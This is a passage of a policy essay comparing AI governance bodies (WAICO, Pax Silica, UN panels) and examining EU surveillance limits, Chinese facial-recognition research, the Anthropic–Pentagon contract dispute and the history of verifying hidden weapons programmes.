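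They finished the draft in June 2026, a month before the signing, so they coded WAICO from Chinese statements about what it would be. Their score of one out of five for WAICO's institutional machinery is already out of date, because the agreement provides for a charter, a secretariat, voting rules, a defined membership and a way of raising money. They have not tested whether other people would give the same scores. Four of the five researchers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and the fifth works in Brazil, one of WAICO's founders. They have published their data, so readers can check it, but they chose the fifteen cases and the themes in the formula themselves.

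A larger problem is that the coding relies on what bodies say about themselves. GPAI counts as a body with a values test, although it admitted Saudi Arabia. The safety institutes' network gets the same label, although its membership follows alignment with the United States more closely than it follows democracy.

Guey and colleagues predicted that WAICO would draw its members mainly from developing countries absent from Western-led bodies, set no political condition for membership, and share few members with GPAI. All three predictions have held so far, but they were fairly safe, since China had already announced an organisation for developing countries and most GPAI members belong to the OECD.

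### Pax Silica

The comparison omits Pax Silica, the newest American initiative, which fits badly into a division between Western bodies that test members' values and a Chinese one that doesn't. Seven countries signed the Pax Silica Declaration in December 2025: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. ITIF (2026), a technology-policy think tank in Washington, counted 25 signatories by August.

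Pax Silica's signatories include two Gulf monarchies that V-Dem classes as closed autocracies. Qatar joined on 12 January 2026, according to its Ministry of Commerce and Industry's *Qatar and the United States Sign the “Pax Silica” Declaration* (2026), and the United Arab Emirates signed the same week. Kazakhstan, also an autocracy, joined in June.

The *Pax Silica Declaration* is a short, non-binding text that mentions neither democracy nor human rights. Its signatories want to work with "trusted partners" and with suppliers "committed to fair market practices", and they object to dumping and to production far beyond demand, which are common Western complaints about China. This language could support an economic condition of membership. But state-owned companies dominate much of the economy in Qatar and the Emirates, so the organisers can't have applied such a condition very strictly.

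Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state who leads Pax Silica, called it a "coalition of capabilities", as The Tech Capital reports. On this view, governments qualify by what they contribute to the supply chain. Japan brings advanced manufacturing, South Korea makes chips, Australia has minerals, and the Gulf states offer cheap energy and capital. This explains why a monarchy might be welcome, but not why China is left out, since it has more of most of these capabilities than any signatory except the United States. Members must also be politically trusted. In *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), the European Commission described the participants as "trusted allies and partners" when it signed for the EU in June. *Pax Silica*, an analysis from Spain's Elcano Royal Institute, calls the aim a "political and material perimeter".

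In November ten governments went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration, which aims to prevent the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive AI technology. Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, reports that the ten were Pax Silica's seven original signatories and India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. According to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), they promised to treat protecting AI supply chains as a shared task.

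The United States brought two autocracies into a declaration on sharing powerful technology, the area where the case for a democracy test is strongest. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* reports that one of them, the United Arab Emirates, had proposed a technical safeguard that would check where advanced American chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised. Such a system could show that chips had not gone to China. It would be less likely to show whether a government was using them to read its citizens' messages, unless the members had agreed to prohibit that use.

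### The letter to 35 countries

The American draft letter of August 2026 gives the clearest evidence of what Washington looks for in partners. It would tell governments to choose between the two camps. The letter is addressed to the 35 countries that in June signed an "AI Opportunity Statement" expressing a "shared vision" with the United States. Some of those countries have not joined Pax Silica.

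State Department officials wrote in the draft letter that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing", according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026). They ruled out combining Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The officials did not name China in the text, but an American official told Reuters it was hard to see how a trusted partner could also sign up to a Chinese initiative with a competing vision. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose*, points out that the letter would add a demand for exclusivity to a non-binding framework. The draft was undated, and Reuters could not establish when officials would send it or whether they would change it first, so it shows what some officials wanted rather than settled policy.

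Kazakhstan had prompted the alarm. In June the State Department celebrated it as the first Central Asian country in Pax Silica and a valuable source of minerals. In July it became a founding member of WAICO, and in August it was the only country known to belong to both. American officials objected to its WAICO membership, though its system of government had not changed since June. The draft letter's condition is therefore a test of geopolitical alignment.

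The same pattern appears if the rule in the draft is applied to four countries.

| Country | V-Dem class | WAICO founder? | Result under the draft's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Democracy | No | Could stay in Pax Silica |
| United Arab Emirates | Autocracy | No | Could stay in Pax Silica |
| Brazil | Democracy | Yes | Could not join without leaving WAICO |
| Kazakhstan | Autocracy | Yes | Would have to leave one of the two |

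An alignment test is easy to administer because officials only have to check a list of signatories, rather than judge whether an election was fair. It also reflects a reasonable worry that a country with close ties to both powers could pass American chips or know-how to China. But WAICO membership is a crude measure of that risk. A government can fill its networks with Chinese equipment without joining WAICO, and a member might do little more than send officials on training courses.

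China also has no way to pass this test. Its leaders could in theory pass a democracy test by holding free elections, or meet a technical condition by admitting inspectors, but they can't side with the United States against China. A coalition built on this principle may protect supply chains, but it can't also be the agency that inspects Chinese data centres. It could even hinder the creation of such an agency if American officials came to see any new body with Chinese membership as "duplicative" and pressed their partners to stay out.

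### Chinese and critical views of WAICO

Chinese officials present WAICO as a way to help countries that have not benefited from the AI boom. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) calls it multilateralism in practice and a response to the Global South's appeals to narrow the technology gap. When China ratified the agreement, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun promised practical cooperation and training for developing countries and invited more of them to join.

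The need is real. Guey and colleagues found that none of the eight Western and like-minded bodies they coded made closing this gap a central goal, while six of the other seven did. It is less certain that WAICO will meet it. Reuters reported in August that Beijing was considering restricting foreign access to some of China's leading models, which would leave WAICO with less to share.

In *China's Pivot on Global AI*, a more critical essay for the Carnegie Endowment, Basu (2026) expected China to use WAICO to settle common positions with developing countries and then promote those positions at the UN. China already had some practice at this. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese-sponsored resolution that linked AI with development and national sovereignty. The group that proposed it, co-chaired by China and Zambia, has about 80 members. Basu also warned that a Chinese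 language model might censor subjects such as the right to protest wherever people used it.

Guey and colleagues are more sympathetic to WAICO than Basu is, but they expect it to play much the same role, as "a caucus with an address". If they and Basu are right, admitting members without conditions suits WAICO's purpose well. A caucus mainly needs a large membership, and an autocracy's vote in the General Assembly counts as much as a democracy's. A regulator would need to deal with members that break its rules.

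Two months before the signing, Basu wrote that developing countries had not backed Beijing's new institutions, but that judgement is now out of date. Even so, countries can join an organisation that requires so little without endorsing Chinese censorship, and Brazil and Senegal remain in GPAI. Basu also criticises Washington, which withdrew in 2026 from the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes human rights online. Basu argues that developing countries should not have to choose between Chinese expansion and the Trump administration's "unpredictable mercantilism".

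### The UN's panel and dialogue

Governments that don't want to choose a bloc can also work through the UN. In August 2025 the General Assembly set the terms for two new bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who assess the evidence on AI's effects. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum open to every member state, first met in July 2026.

Guey and colleagues gave these bodies an orientation score of zero because they combine a development agenda with a commitment to human rights. The bodies discuss human rights but do not make them a condition of entry, so China takes part on the same terms as Norway. This arrangement is weaker than the Helsinki Final Act, because a government can attend the Global Dialogue without promising anything about its own conduct.

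Magliveras thinks neither UN body can lead to binding rules and notes that nobody is discussing a treaty. That matters little for a scientific panel, but it means the UN bodies can't replace an agency with inspectors.

WAICO could still influence the UN panel and the Dialogue. Magliveras suggests that if WAICO produced AI guidelines first, the panel or the Dialogue might find it hard to ignore them. Governments that want human rights in any UN text therefore have a reason to take part in both. They would not start from a weak position, because WAICO's 38 founders make up only about a fifth of the UN's 193 members, and China would still have to persuade many governments outside it.

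## Limits on surveillance as a condition: EU data transfers, the EU AI Act and UNESCO

Neither WAICO nor Pax Silica limits surveillance by its members, but the European Union already applies a surveillance condition to foreign governments, including friendly ones. The condition covers personal data that companies send out of Europe, such as customer records and social media accounts.

### How the EU decides where data may go

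A company can send personal data freely from the EU to another country only if the European Commission has issued an "adequacy decision" for that country. *Explaining data adequacy* (Rijo, 2026) describes the standard as protection "essentially equivalent" to that under EU law. The Commission must consider the rule of law, the independence of the country's privacy regulator, and police and intelligence agencies' access to data. Japan, South Korea, Israel and Britain have adequacy decisions.

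China has no adequacy decision. Companies can still send data there under standard contracts that the Commission has approved, but they must first check that local surveillance law doesn't stop the contract from protecting the data. In May 2025 Ireland's regulator fined TikTok €530 million, mainly because the company hadn't shown that European users' data was adequately protected when its staff in China accessed it.

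The United States has been the hardest case. In 2000 the Commission approved an arrangement called Safe Harbour, under which American companies promised to follow European privacy principles. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), revealed how much data American intelligence collected from internet companies. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, then complained to the Irish regulator about Facebook, and the case reached the EU's Court of Justice.

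The court has struck down two EU-US data-transfer deals over privacy and redress, as the law firm WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025) summarises. The first was Safe Harbour, in *Schrems I* in October 2015. The court held that giving the authorities general access to the content of people's communications violates the essence of the right to privacy, and it objected that Europeans had no legal remedy. The Commission approved a replacement, Privacy Shield, in 2016. The court struck it down in *Schrems II* in July 2020, because American surveillance went beyond what was strictly necessary and the official who handled complaints could not bind the intelligence agencies.

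President Biden responded with an executive order in October 2022. The order required intelligence agencies to collect only what was necessary and proportionate to a listed objective, though it still permitted bulk collection for some purposes. It also allowed Europeans to complain to an official in the intelligence service and then appeal to a new Data Protection Review Court, whose decisions bind the agencies. The Commission approved a third deal, the Data Privacy Framework, on that basis in July 2023.

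### The framework in 2026

Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, challenged the new framework at the EU's General Court, which sits below the Court of Justice, and lost in September 2025. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *EU General Court Upholds EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework*, the judges held that bulk collection needs court review afterwards but not permission in advance. Latombe appealed. An analysis in the American legal publication Lawfare called the framework politically fragile even after the ruling.

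In June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president could remove members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without cause. The FTC enforces the promises that American companies make under the framework. Schrems now leads a campaign group, noyb, which counted 259 references to the FTC in the EU's decision. The group argues in *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* that the whole structure has collapsed and that the Commission should withdraw its approval. The EU's board of privacy regulators asked for a review in July.

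EU and US officials disagree with noyb. Duball (2026) reports in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* that in November the Commission's Louisa Klingvall said the ruling was chiefly about the commercial side of the deal, not government access to data. More than 3,700 organisations were using the framework by then. Latombe's appeal was still pending, and Schrems's lawyers had been drafting another challenge.

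Klingvall's distinction is sound, but noyb has a stronger point about surveillance. The Data Protection Review Court is part of the Justice Department, and its independence depends on an executive order that the president can change at any time. In January 2025, President Trump removed three members of the board that oversees the safeguards, leaving it with too few members to act.

### Enforcing a condition on an ally

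The EU's condition had some effect. The American government probably gave foreigners new protections only because its companies wanted European data. But nine years passed between Snowden's disclosures and Biden's order, and Congress never put the protections into law.

Most of the pressure came from Schrems and the judges. The Commission approved the United States three times. It can suspend, amend or repeal its decision, according to IAPP's *European General Court dismisses Latombe challenge, upholds EU-US Data Privacy Framework*, but it has kept defending the deal, and it also has to protect trade with an ally. EU privacy law let Schrems, then a student, start a case that ended a deal between two governments, whereas the EU's agreements with developing countries gave victims no way to start one.

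However, companies kept transferring data after the judgments by switching to standard contracts. Facebook's parent company, Meta, was still sending data to the United States when the Irish regulator fined it €1.2 billion in 2023. Two months later, the new framework made the transfers lawful again.

American officials have long complained, with some merit, that the EU asks more of them than of its own members. The EU treaties leave national security to each member state, so the Commission never examines French intelligence as it examines the NSA. European courts do hear cases against member states' surveillance, which reduces the difference in treatment but doesn't remove it.

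### What the EU AI Act bans

The EU's AI Act regulates AI within the EU. Article 5 has banned certain practices since February 2025, and three of the bans concern surveillance most directly.

| Practice | What Article 5 bans | What remains legal |
|---|---|---|
| Social scoring | Rating people over time by their behaviour or personal traits, if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated setting or out of proportion to what they did | Ratings for a specific purpose, such as a credit check based on financial records |
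| Face scraping | AI systems that build or expand facial-recognition databases by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras | Collecting images of a particular person |
| Live biometric identification | Police use in public places of systems that identify people at a distance as they pass | Searches for certain victims and missing people, for suspects in listed serious crimes, and to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack |

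The third ban has the most detailed exceptions. A member state must first pass a law allowing its police to use these exceptions. The police must then assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system and get approval from a judge or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start without approval but must ask for it within 24 hours. If they are refused, they must stop and delete the results. National authorities send annual reports to the Commission, which publishes totals.

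These rules are much easier to check than a general promise to respect privacy, but they apply only to live identification. Police may search recorded footage under weaker rules, and scanning a recording of a protest can reveal who attended almost as well as scanning it live. The Act also doesn't stop a European company from selling a banned system abroad.

The largest gap is in Article 2, which excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, even if a private contractor runs them. An intelligence agency could therefore use live facial recognition for national security without the approval that the police need, unless national law required it. The Council of Europe's AI convention has a similar exemption. If China accepted Article 5 word for word, along with this exclusion, its Ministry of State Security could continue its current surveillance.

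### UNESCO's broader promise

On 23 November 2021, UNESCO's member states adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (UNESCO, 2021). Computer Weekly's *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation* quotes its clause on surveillance: "AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". China accepted the text. The United States was not a UNESCO member at the time.

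The clause goes further than Article 5 because it applies to all mass surveillance and lists no exceptions. But it is much weaker in practice, because governments apply the Recommendation voluntarily and it neither defines mass surveillance nor provides penalties. Global Issues' *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) pointed out that the members included countries known to carry out such surveillance. UNESCO's spokeswoman for the guidelines did not name any offenders, according to the South China Morning Post's *UN agency pushes global AI ethics norm*.

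Chinese police practice is hard to reconcile with the clause. In August 2018 a city police department in Heilongjiang province signed a contract for a facial-recognition system covering at least 30 million people, roughly the province's population. In Xinjiang, the police have combined checkpoints, cameras and phone searches in a system that flags people, mainly Uyghurs and other Muslims, for investigation.

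The case on social scoring is weaker. China has no single national score for citizens, despite many reports of one. Its courts keep a blacklist of people who ignore judgments against them, and people on it cannot buy plane or high-speed rail tickets. Officials can compile such a list without AI, so neither UNESCO's clause nor Article 5 clearly covers it.

China's own facial-recognition rules took effect in June 2025. Organisations must have a specific purpose and a real need to use the technology. In most cases they must get consent, and they must offer another way to prove identity where one would work. The rules ban facial recognition in hotel rooms, changing rooms and public toilets. Anyone who stores the faces of 100,000 people or more must register with the authorities.

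These are useful protections against intrusive shops and landlords. But the rules allow cameras in public places where they are necessary for public security, and the police, who helped write the rules, have a large say in what counts as necessary. China can therefore have a strict privacy law and still watch its population. If founders asked only whether an applicant had "rules on facial recognition", China would meet the condition.

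### Does facial recognition suppress protest?

The best evidence on what Chinese police gain from facial recognition comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023). The paper uses 9,267 reports of local unrest between 2014 and 2020, covering protests, political demands and threats, from a global database of news articles. It also uses 28,023 contracts in which public-security agencies bought from facial-recognition companies, identified among almost three million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019.

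They first asked whether unrest led the police to buy more facial recognition. They compared each prefecture (an administrative area usually centred on a city) with itself over time and removed nationwide trends. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, a measure of its typical variation, police purchases rose by about 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest increased.

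A local economic slump, for example, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases. Beraja and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only the unrest they could predict from the weather and the presence of unrest elsewhere in China that day. A thunderstorm can keep people at home, but it gives the police no obvious reason to buy software. The estimated effect was larger in this analysis, at 0.35 to 0.38.

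The police buy the most facial recognition where they expect trouble, so it was harder to establish whether the purchases worked. The economists tested whether weather that usually brings people out to protest had less effect where the police already owned more of the technology.

| Technology already bought (one standard deviation more) | Change in the effect of protest-friendly weather |
|---|---|
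| Facial recognition for public security | Smaller by about a quarter |
| Facial recognition and high-resolution cameras together | Smaller by about half |
| Cameras alone | No significant change |
| Facial recognition for other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools | No significant change |

The last row makes it less likely that the police figures simply reflect richer or better-run local governments. Still, the purchases, unlike the weather, were not random. The main estimate of a quarter is also statistically weak, though somewhat firmer after controlling for population. The contracts show what the police bought but not how they used it. The study makes it likely that facial recognition reduces protest in China, but the size of the effect remains uncertain. It doesn't claim that AI is the main reason for the country's political stability.

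The contracts also helped the companies. Within two years of a first police contract in an area with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 49 per cent, and many were for commercial customers. Its chance of starting to export tripled. A limit on surveillance would therefore deprive the Chinese government of a tool that appears to work and a source of support for its AI industry. The government would lose less of both by admitting inspectors to a data centre.

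### Anthropic and the US Department of Defense

Democracies would have to accept the same limit, and a dispute that became public in February 2026 suggests that the US government would resist it. The AI company Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the US Department of Defense under terms that excluded mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted the right to use the models "for any lawful purpose", according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a god complex* (2026).

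Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he argued that the law had not kept up with AI. American agencies can buy records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but AI can automatically combine them into a detailed picture of each person's life, across the whole population. On this argument, a government could carry out mass surveillance without breaking the law.

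OpenAI, a rival company, reached an agreement with the department the next day. The contract permits "all lawful purposes", but according to *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026), the two sides soon added a ban on deliberately tracking Americans, including with purchased data. OpenAI also reports that the department considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it. The disagreement with Anthropic was therefore partly about who should set the limits. The department could reasonably object to a private company deciding what an elected government's armed forces may do.

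In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws. A federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation in August as unlawful retaliation for the company's views. In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other 2–1. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority considered it reasonable to designate a company that had refused these uses, and cited the danger that an overly restricted model might shut down during a military operation. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to grant it.

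If the American government punishes a supplier for keeping a surveillance limit in a contract, it will probably not welcome a similar limit that foreigners can inspect. China's negotiators would quickly cite the dispute. But it also supports the argument that democracies are easier to check, because Anthropic published its objections, sued the government and won one of its two cases. A Chinese company that refused a request from the Ministry of Public Security could not expect such a hearing, and outsiders might never learn of the request.

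### A commitment that outsiders could check

"No mass surveillance" is too vague to use as a condition of membership, since every government would claim to meet it. The table divides the promise into five parts, drawing on Article 5 and the OpenAI contract.

| Element | Draft wording | What an outsider could observe |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Public bodies and their contractors may not use AI to identify, track or score people in the country, or to read their communications, except under the rules below. This includes data they buy. | Surveillance laws, procurement notices, suppliers' announcements |
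| Suspicion | Each search must target a named or described person, or a specific place and time, and state the facts that link the target to a listed crime or threat. | Legal definitions, the number of people a system must cover according to its tender |
| Independent authorisation | A judge or authority that ministers cannot instruct or dismiss must approve each search in advance, or within 24 hours in an emergency. | Rules on appointment and dismissal, yearly totals of requests and refusals, audit logs |
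| Retention | The operator must delete data on people who do not match the target within 24 hours. | Storage periods in laws and tenders, audit logs of deletions |
| Exceptions | The treaty lists every exception. Each use needs authorisation and counts towards a published total. | Emergency decrees, yearly totals, audit logs |

The limits on surveillance have to cover purchased data, or an agency could buy data it isn't allowed to collect. They protect everyone in the country but don't restrict spying abroad, which neither the United States nor China would give up. That omission would disappoint Max Schrems, whose court cases concerned a foreign government's access to Europeans' data.

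The suspicion rule is written to avoid a weakness in OpenAI's contract, which bars "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance of Americans. Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense* raises the question of what this means for people whose information an agency gathers incidentally in a large dataset. An outsider can't observe an agency's intentions, but a tender for a system that must recognise 30 million faces is hard to explain as a search for named suspects.

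Independent authorisation is the hardest requirement to include in a human-rights condition without also testing regime type. Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party, so no Chinese judge would qualify. China could meet the requirement only by creating an authority that the party doesn't control, which comes close to changing its form of government. The founders could instead accept international auditors, who would check a random sample of searches afterwards. This would be compatible with one-party rule, although Beijing would probably refuse it as an intrusion on its police. American law might also fail the original requirement if presidents can dismiss the people who authorise surveillance.

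The retention rule would also require changes. A Chinese regulation in force since April 2025 makes operators of public-security cameras keep footage for at least 30 days. A 24-hour limit could apply only to the results of AI analysis, such as the list of faces a system recognised, and let the police keep the video. But they could then analyse the same footage again, so each new search would need its own authorisation.

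The draft gives governments no general exception for national security, which would be its least popular feature. EU governments insisted on such an exclusion in the AI Act, and most would probably reject a treaty without one. A compromise could let intelligence agencies keep the details secret while requiring authorisation and a yearly total. If the founders accepted a full exception, the condition would apply mainly to ordinary policing, and repressive governments would move their surveillance to another ministry.

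### How good the evidence would be

Laws are the easiest evidence to collect but also the easiest to misread, as the Chinese facial-recognition rules show. Procurement notices are more informative because officials write them to get equipment delivered rather than to impress foreigners. They can give the buyer, date, price and size of a system, and Beraja and colleagues used them to trace tens of thousands of police purchases. But a government that knew inspectors were reading its notices could stop publishing them just when an agency began to rely on them. The treaty should therefore require governments to publish them.

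Outsiders can check a country's surveillance through its exports. AI has no international trade code, so Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, built their own list of deals from company websites and news reports. They started with the 1,300 sources in a Carnegie Endowment report, confirmed 313 deals, and then searched for announcements by nearly 2,900 surveillance companies. They ended with 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021. China was the exporter in 250 of them, more than any other country, followed by the United States with 215.

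After accounting for imports of other advanced technologies, the study found that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy surveillance AI from China, and more so in years of political unrest. In absolute numbers, strong democracies bought more surveillance AI, averaging 18 deals each against 8.5 for other countries. A deal therefore does not prove repression, since a city may want cameras to manage traffic. Democratic institutions also tended to weaken in countries that imported Chinese systems during unrest, but those governments may have been planning a crackdown anyway.

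An AI agency could monitor a ban on exporting certain systems more easily than a limit on what the police do at home. Companies proudly announce many of these sales, even to governments with poor human-rights records, though American companies may keep quiet about some. Buyers abroad also keep records that the exporting government can't control. But the ban would protect only people in the importing countries, not the exporter's own citizens.

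Only audit logs can show how officials use a system. A useful log would record who ran each search, the target, the authorisation number and the time of deletion. The software can link each entry mathematically to the one before, so that inspectors can detect if anyone later removes one. Inspectors could then compare a sample of entries with the judge's records. This works only for systems the inspectors know about, and a government could run unlawful searches on a second system with no log.

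A supplier can keep its own log if it hosts the model. OpenAI runs its models for the Pentagon in the cloud, where its software can look for prohibited uses and staff with security clearance can observe the work. An AI agency running a monitored service could do the same, but only for the models it hosts. A police force could download an open-weight model, and nobody outside the force would see how it used the model.

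### Why surveillance is harder to detect than frontier training

Developers train frontier models on clusters of 100,000 or more specialised chips, which need large buildings and as much electricity as a city. Surveillance needs far fewer because it mostly runs models that somebody has already trained. A rough estimate is:

Chips = (operations per item × items per second) ÷ (operations per second that each chip delivers)

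An advanced AI chip has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second and might reach 30 per cent of that in practice. A good facial-recognition model uses about 25 billion operations to turn a face into numbers that a computer can compare with those for other faces. A language model needs about two operations per parameter for each token, a unit of text slightly shorter than a word.

| Task | Operations per item | Items per second | Chips needed |
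|---|---|---|---|
| Process one face a second from each of a million cameras | 25 billion | 1 million | About 80 |
| Read 1,000 tokens a day from each of a billion people, using a model with 1 billion parameters | 2 billion | 11.6 million | About 80 |
| The same reading, using a model with 100 billion active parameters | 200 billion | 11.6 million | About 8,000 |

These figures exclude storage, searches of the face database and face detection in video, which many cameras now do themselves. Even if the first two estimates are ten times too low, fewer than 1,000 chips would be enough. A government could spread them across ordinary police server rooms, where they would draw no unusual amount of power. Only the most thorough reading of messages would need a large data centre, and even that would be much smaller than a frontier training cluster.

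A cap on training runs would therefore have almost no effect on surveillance. Inspectors would also learn little from counting chips, because the same server can search for a kidnapped child or identify people at a demonstration. Cameras are easy to see, and a national system needs thousands of operators and suppliers, any of whom might talk. But in a country that punishes people for talking, inspectors would need access to the search logs, which are among the records a security service guards most closely.

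## Verification in closed societies: hidden weapons programmes and AI

A frontier training run is easier to detect than a surveillance system, but a government that had agreed to limit training could still try to hide a run. Supporters of a regime-type test argue that only a free press and protected whistleblowers would expose a hidden run, so a promise from a closed state is worth little. The history of secret weapons programmes supports part of this argument.

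### How five secrets came out

| Government | What it hid | For how long | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | A biological weapons programme that broke the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention | More than 14 years after the treaty took effect | A defector in 1989, President Boris Yeltsin's admission in 1992, then a second defector later that year |
| Iraq before 1991 | Nuclear and biological weapons programmes | About 10 years (nuclear) and 20 years (biological) | Defeat in war, inspectors, import records and defectors |
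| Iraq after 1991 | Records and equipment, which left outsiders unsure that it had destroyed its weapons | 12 years | The invasion of 2003, after which searchers found no stockpiles |
| Iran | Uranium enrichment, including a plant at Natanz | About 17 years for the programme, two for the plant | An exiled opposition group, in August 2002 |
| Israel | A plutonium plant under the Dimona nuclear site | More than 20 years | Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician, in a British newspaper in 1986 |

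The Soviet programme was by far the largest. Much of it belonged to Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian producer of drugs and vaccines. Christopher Davis (1999), in *Nuclear blindness*, estimates that Biopreparat employed 50,000 or more people at its height, with perhaps another 15,000 in military laboratories.

In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 68 people. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) traces how the news got out. A Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt printed a short report that October. American analysts then re-examined satellite images and signals intercepts from the spring and found evidence of roadblocks, decontamination trucks and a visit by the defence minister. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat for the deaths.

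Even in Washington, analysts disagreed about what this evidence showed. The U.S. State Department's *Intelligence Assessment* from 1980 records that most analysts thought an active weapons programme at the site highly probable, while the State Department considered the evidence of current production inadequate. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, whom the CIA had consulted, told the Senate in 1989 that the facts supported the Soviet account.

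In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he revealed that the Soviet biological weapons programme was ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated. In 1992 Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak, and Biopreparat's deputy director, Kanatjan Alibekov (now Ken Alibek), defected later that year. Meselson's team finally reached the city and mapped where the victims had lived and worked. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994) shows that most of them had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the military site.

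Free speech might have exposed the Soviet programme much earlier. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* reports that workers at the site had raised concerns about clogged filters and airborne spores, but they could not take those concerns to a newspaper or court. Soviet journalists began demanding an investigation in 1990, after censorship had loosened and Pasechnik had already disclosed the programme.

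Israel is the main example of a democracy that hid a nuclear weapons programme. It had competitive elections and a lively press, yet military censorship and loyal staff kept the work at its Dimona site secret for decades. American officials visited the site in the 1960s without finding the underground plant. Mordechai Vanunu, a former Dimona technician, had to go to a foreign newspaper, and Israeli agents abducted him in Rome days before it published his story. He spent 18 years in prison, more than 11 of them in solitary confinement. Israel had never joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), so it did not breach the treaty, but a democracy that had signed could presumably have kept the same secret.

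In none of these cases did journalists inside the country make the first important disclosure. Iran's came from exiles, whose sources remain disputed.

### A closed society or a weak treaty?

The Biological Weapons Convention didn't provide for inspections, so the Soviet case can't show that they fail in a closed society. Britain's draft had included verification, but American and Soviet negotiators took it out.

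In 1987 the Soviet government signed a treaty to eliminate its intermediate-range nuclear missiles, and American inspectors checked the destruction of more than 1,800 of them. During the same years, Soviet officials were lying about anthrax. American satellites had also found an illegal radar station near Krasnoyarsk in 1983, without help from any Soviet citizen. The society was equally closed in all three cases, but missiles and a giant radar are large and therefore easier to detect than a biological laboratory, which looks much like a vaccine factory.

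Inspections also have to cover the right places. Before 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear research centre, but they checked the material Iraq had declared and missed the secret work. Iran's agreement had a similar weakness because it then required Iran to report a new plant only 180 days before bringing in nuclear material. Building Natanz in secret therefore did not clearly break the rules. Inspectors later found that Iran had concealed imports and experiments it should have reported.

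After the Gulf War, UN inspectors in Iraq had much stronger powers. They uncovered most of the nuclear programme within months, but for another four years Iraq denied having made biological weapons. In July 1995, after inspectors had traced its purchases of material for growing bacteria, Iraq admitted producing biological agents. It admitted filling weapons with them only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected that August. Intrusive inspections worked in one of the world's most repressive states, but the inspectors had a military victory and economic sanctions behind them, and no AI agency would have such power over China.

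Inspectors then struggled to establish that Iraq had disarmed. In 1999 Christopher Davis reported that the UN commission had no confidence that Iraq had given up biological weapons. Braut-Hegghammer explains in *Cheater's Dilemma* that further disclosures made an end to sanctions unlikely, but continued denial also kept them in place. Saddam's fear for his own safety probably mattered too, since inspectors looking for hidden weapons wanted access to the security services that protected him. A closed government that complies with an AI agreement could have the same difficulty proving it.

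Russia's later conduct shows that a country can become more open politically and still keep foreign experts out of its laboratories. British and American experts first visited Biopreparat sites in January 1991, and further visits followed after Russia had an elected president and a much freer press. Russian officials then demanded equal access to American facilities and long negotiations over definitions. The visits stopped, and the main military laboratories stayed closed to visitors.

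### Rotblat's proposal for citizens' reporting

The physicist Joseph Rotblat proposed in *Societal Verification* (1993) that a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons should require every member to make reporting violations a legal right and duty, so that citizens could help find violations that inspectors miss. Citizens would report to an international authority, and scientists would watch for colleagues who suddenly changed jobs or stopped publishing. Unlike the Helsinki monitoring groups, they would have a duty to report under their own country's law.

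Rotblat cited a 1958 poll in six democracies, in which at least half of the respondents in each country said they would report secret nuclear weapons work. The figure was 84 per cent among scientists and engineers, compared with 69 per cent among others. Answering a pollster carries no risk, however, whereas Mordechai Vanunu spent 18 years in prison for disclosing Israel's nuclear weapons programme.

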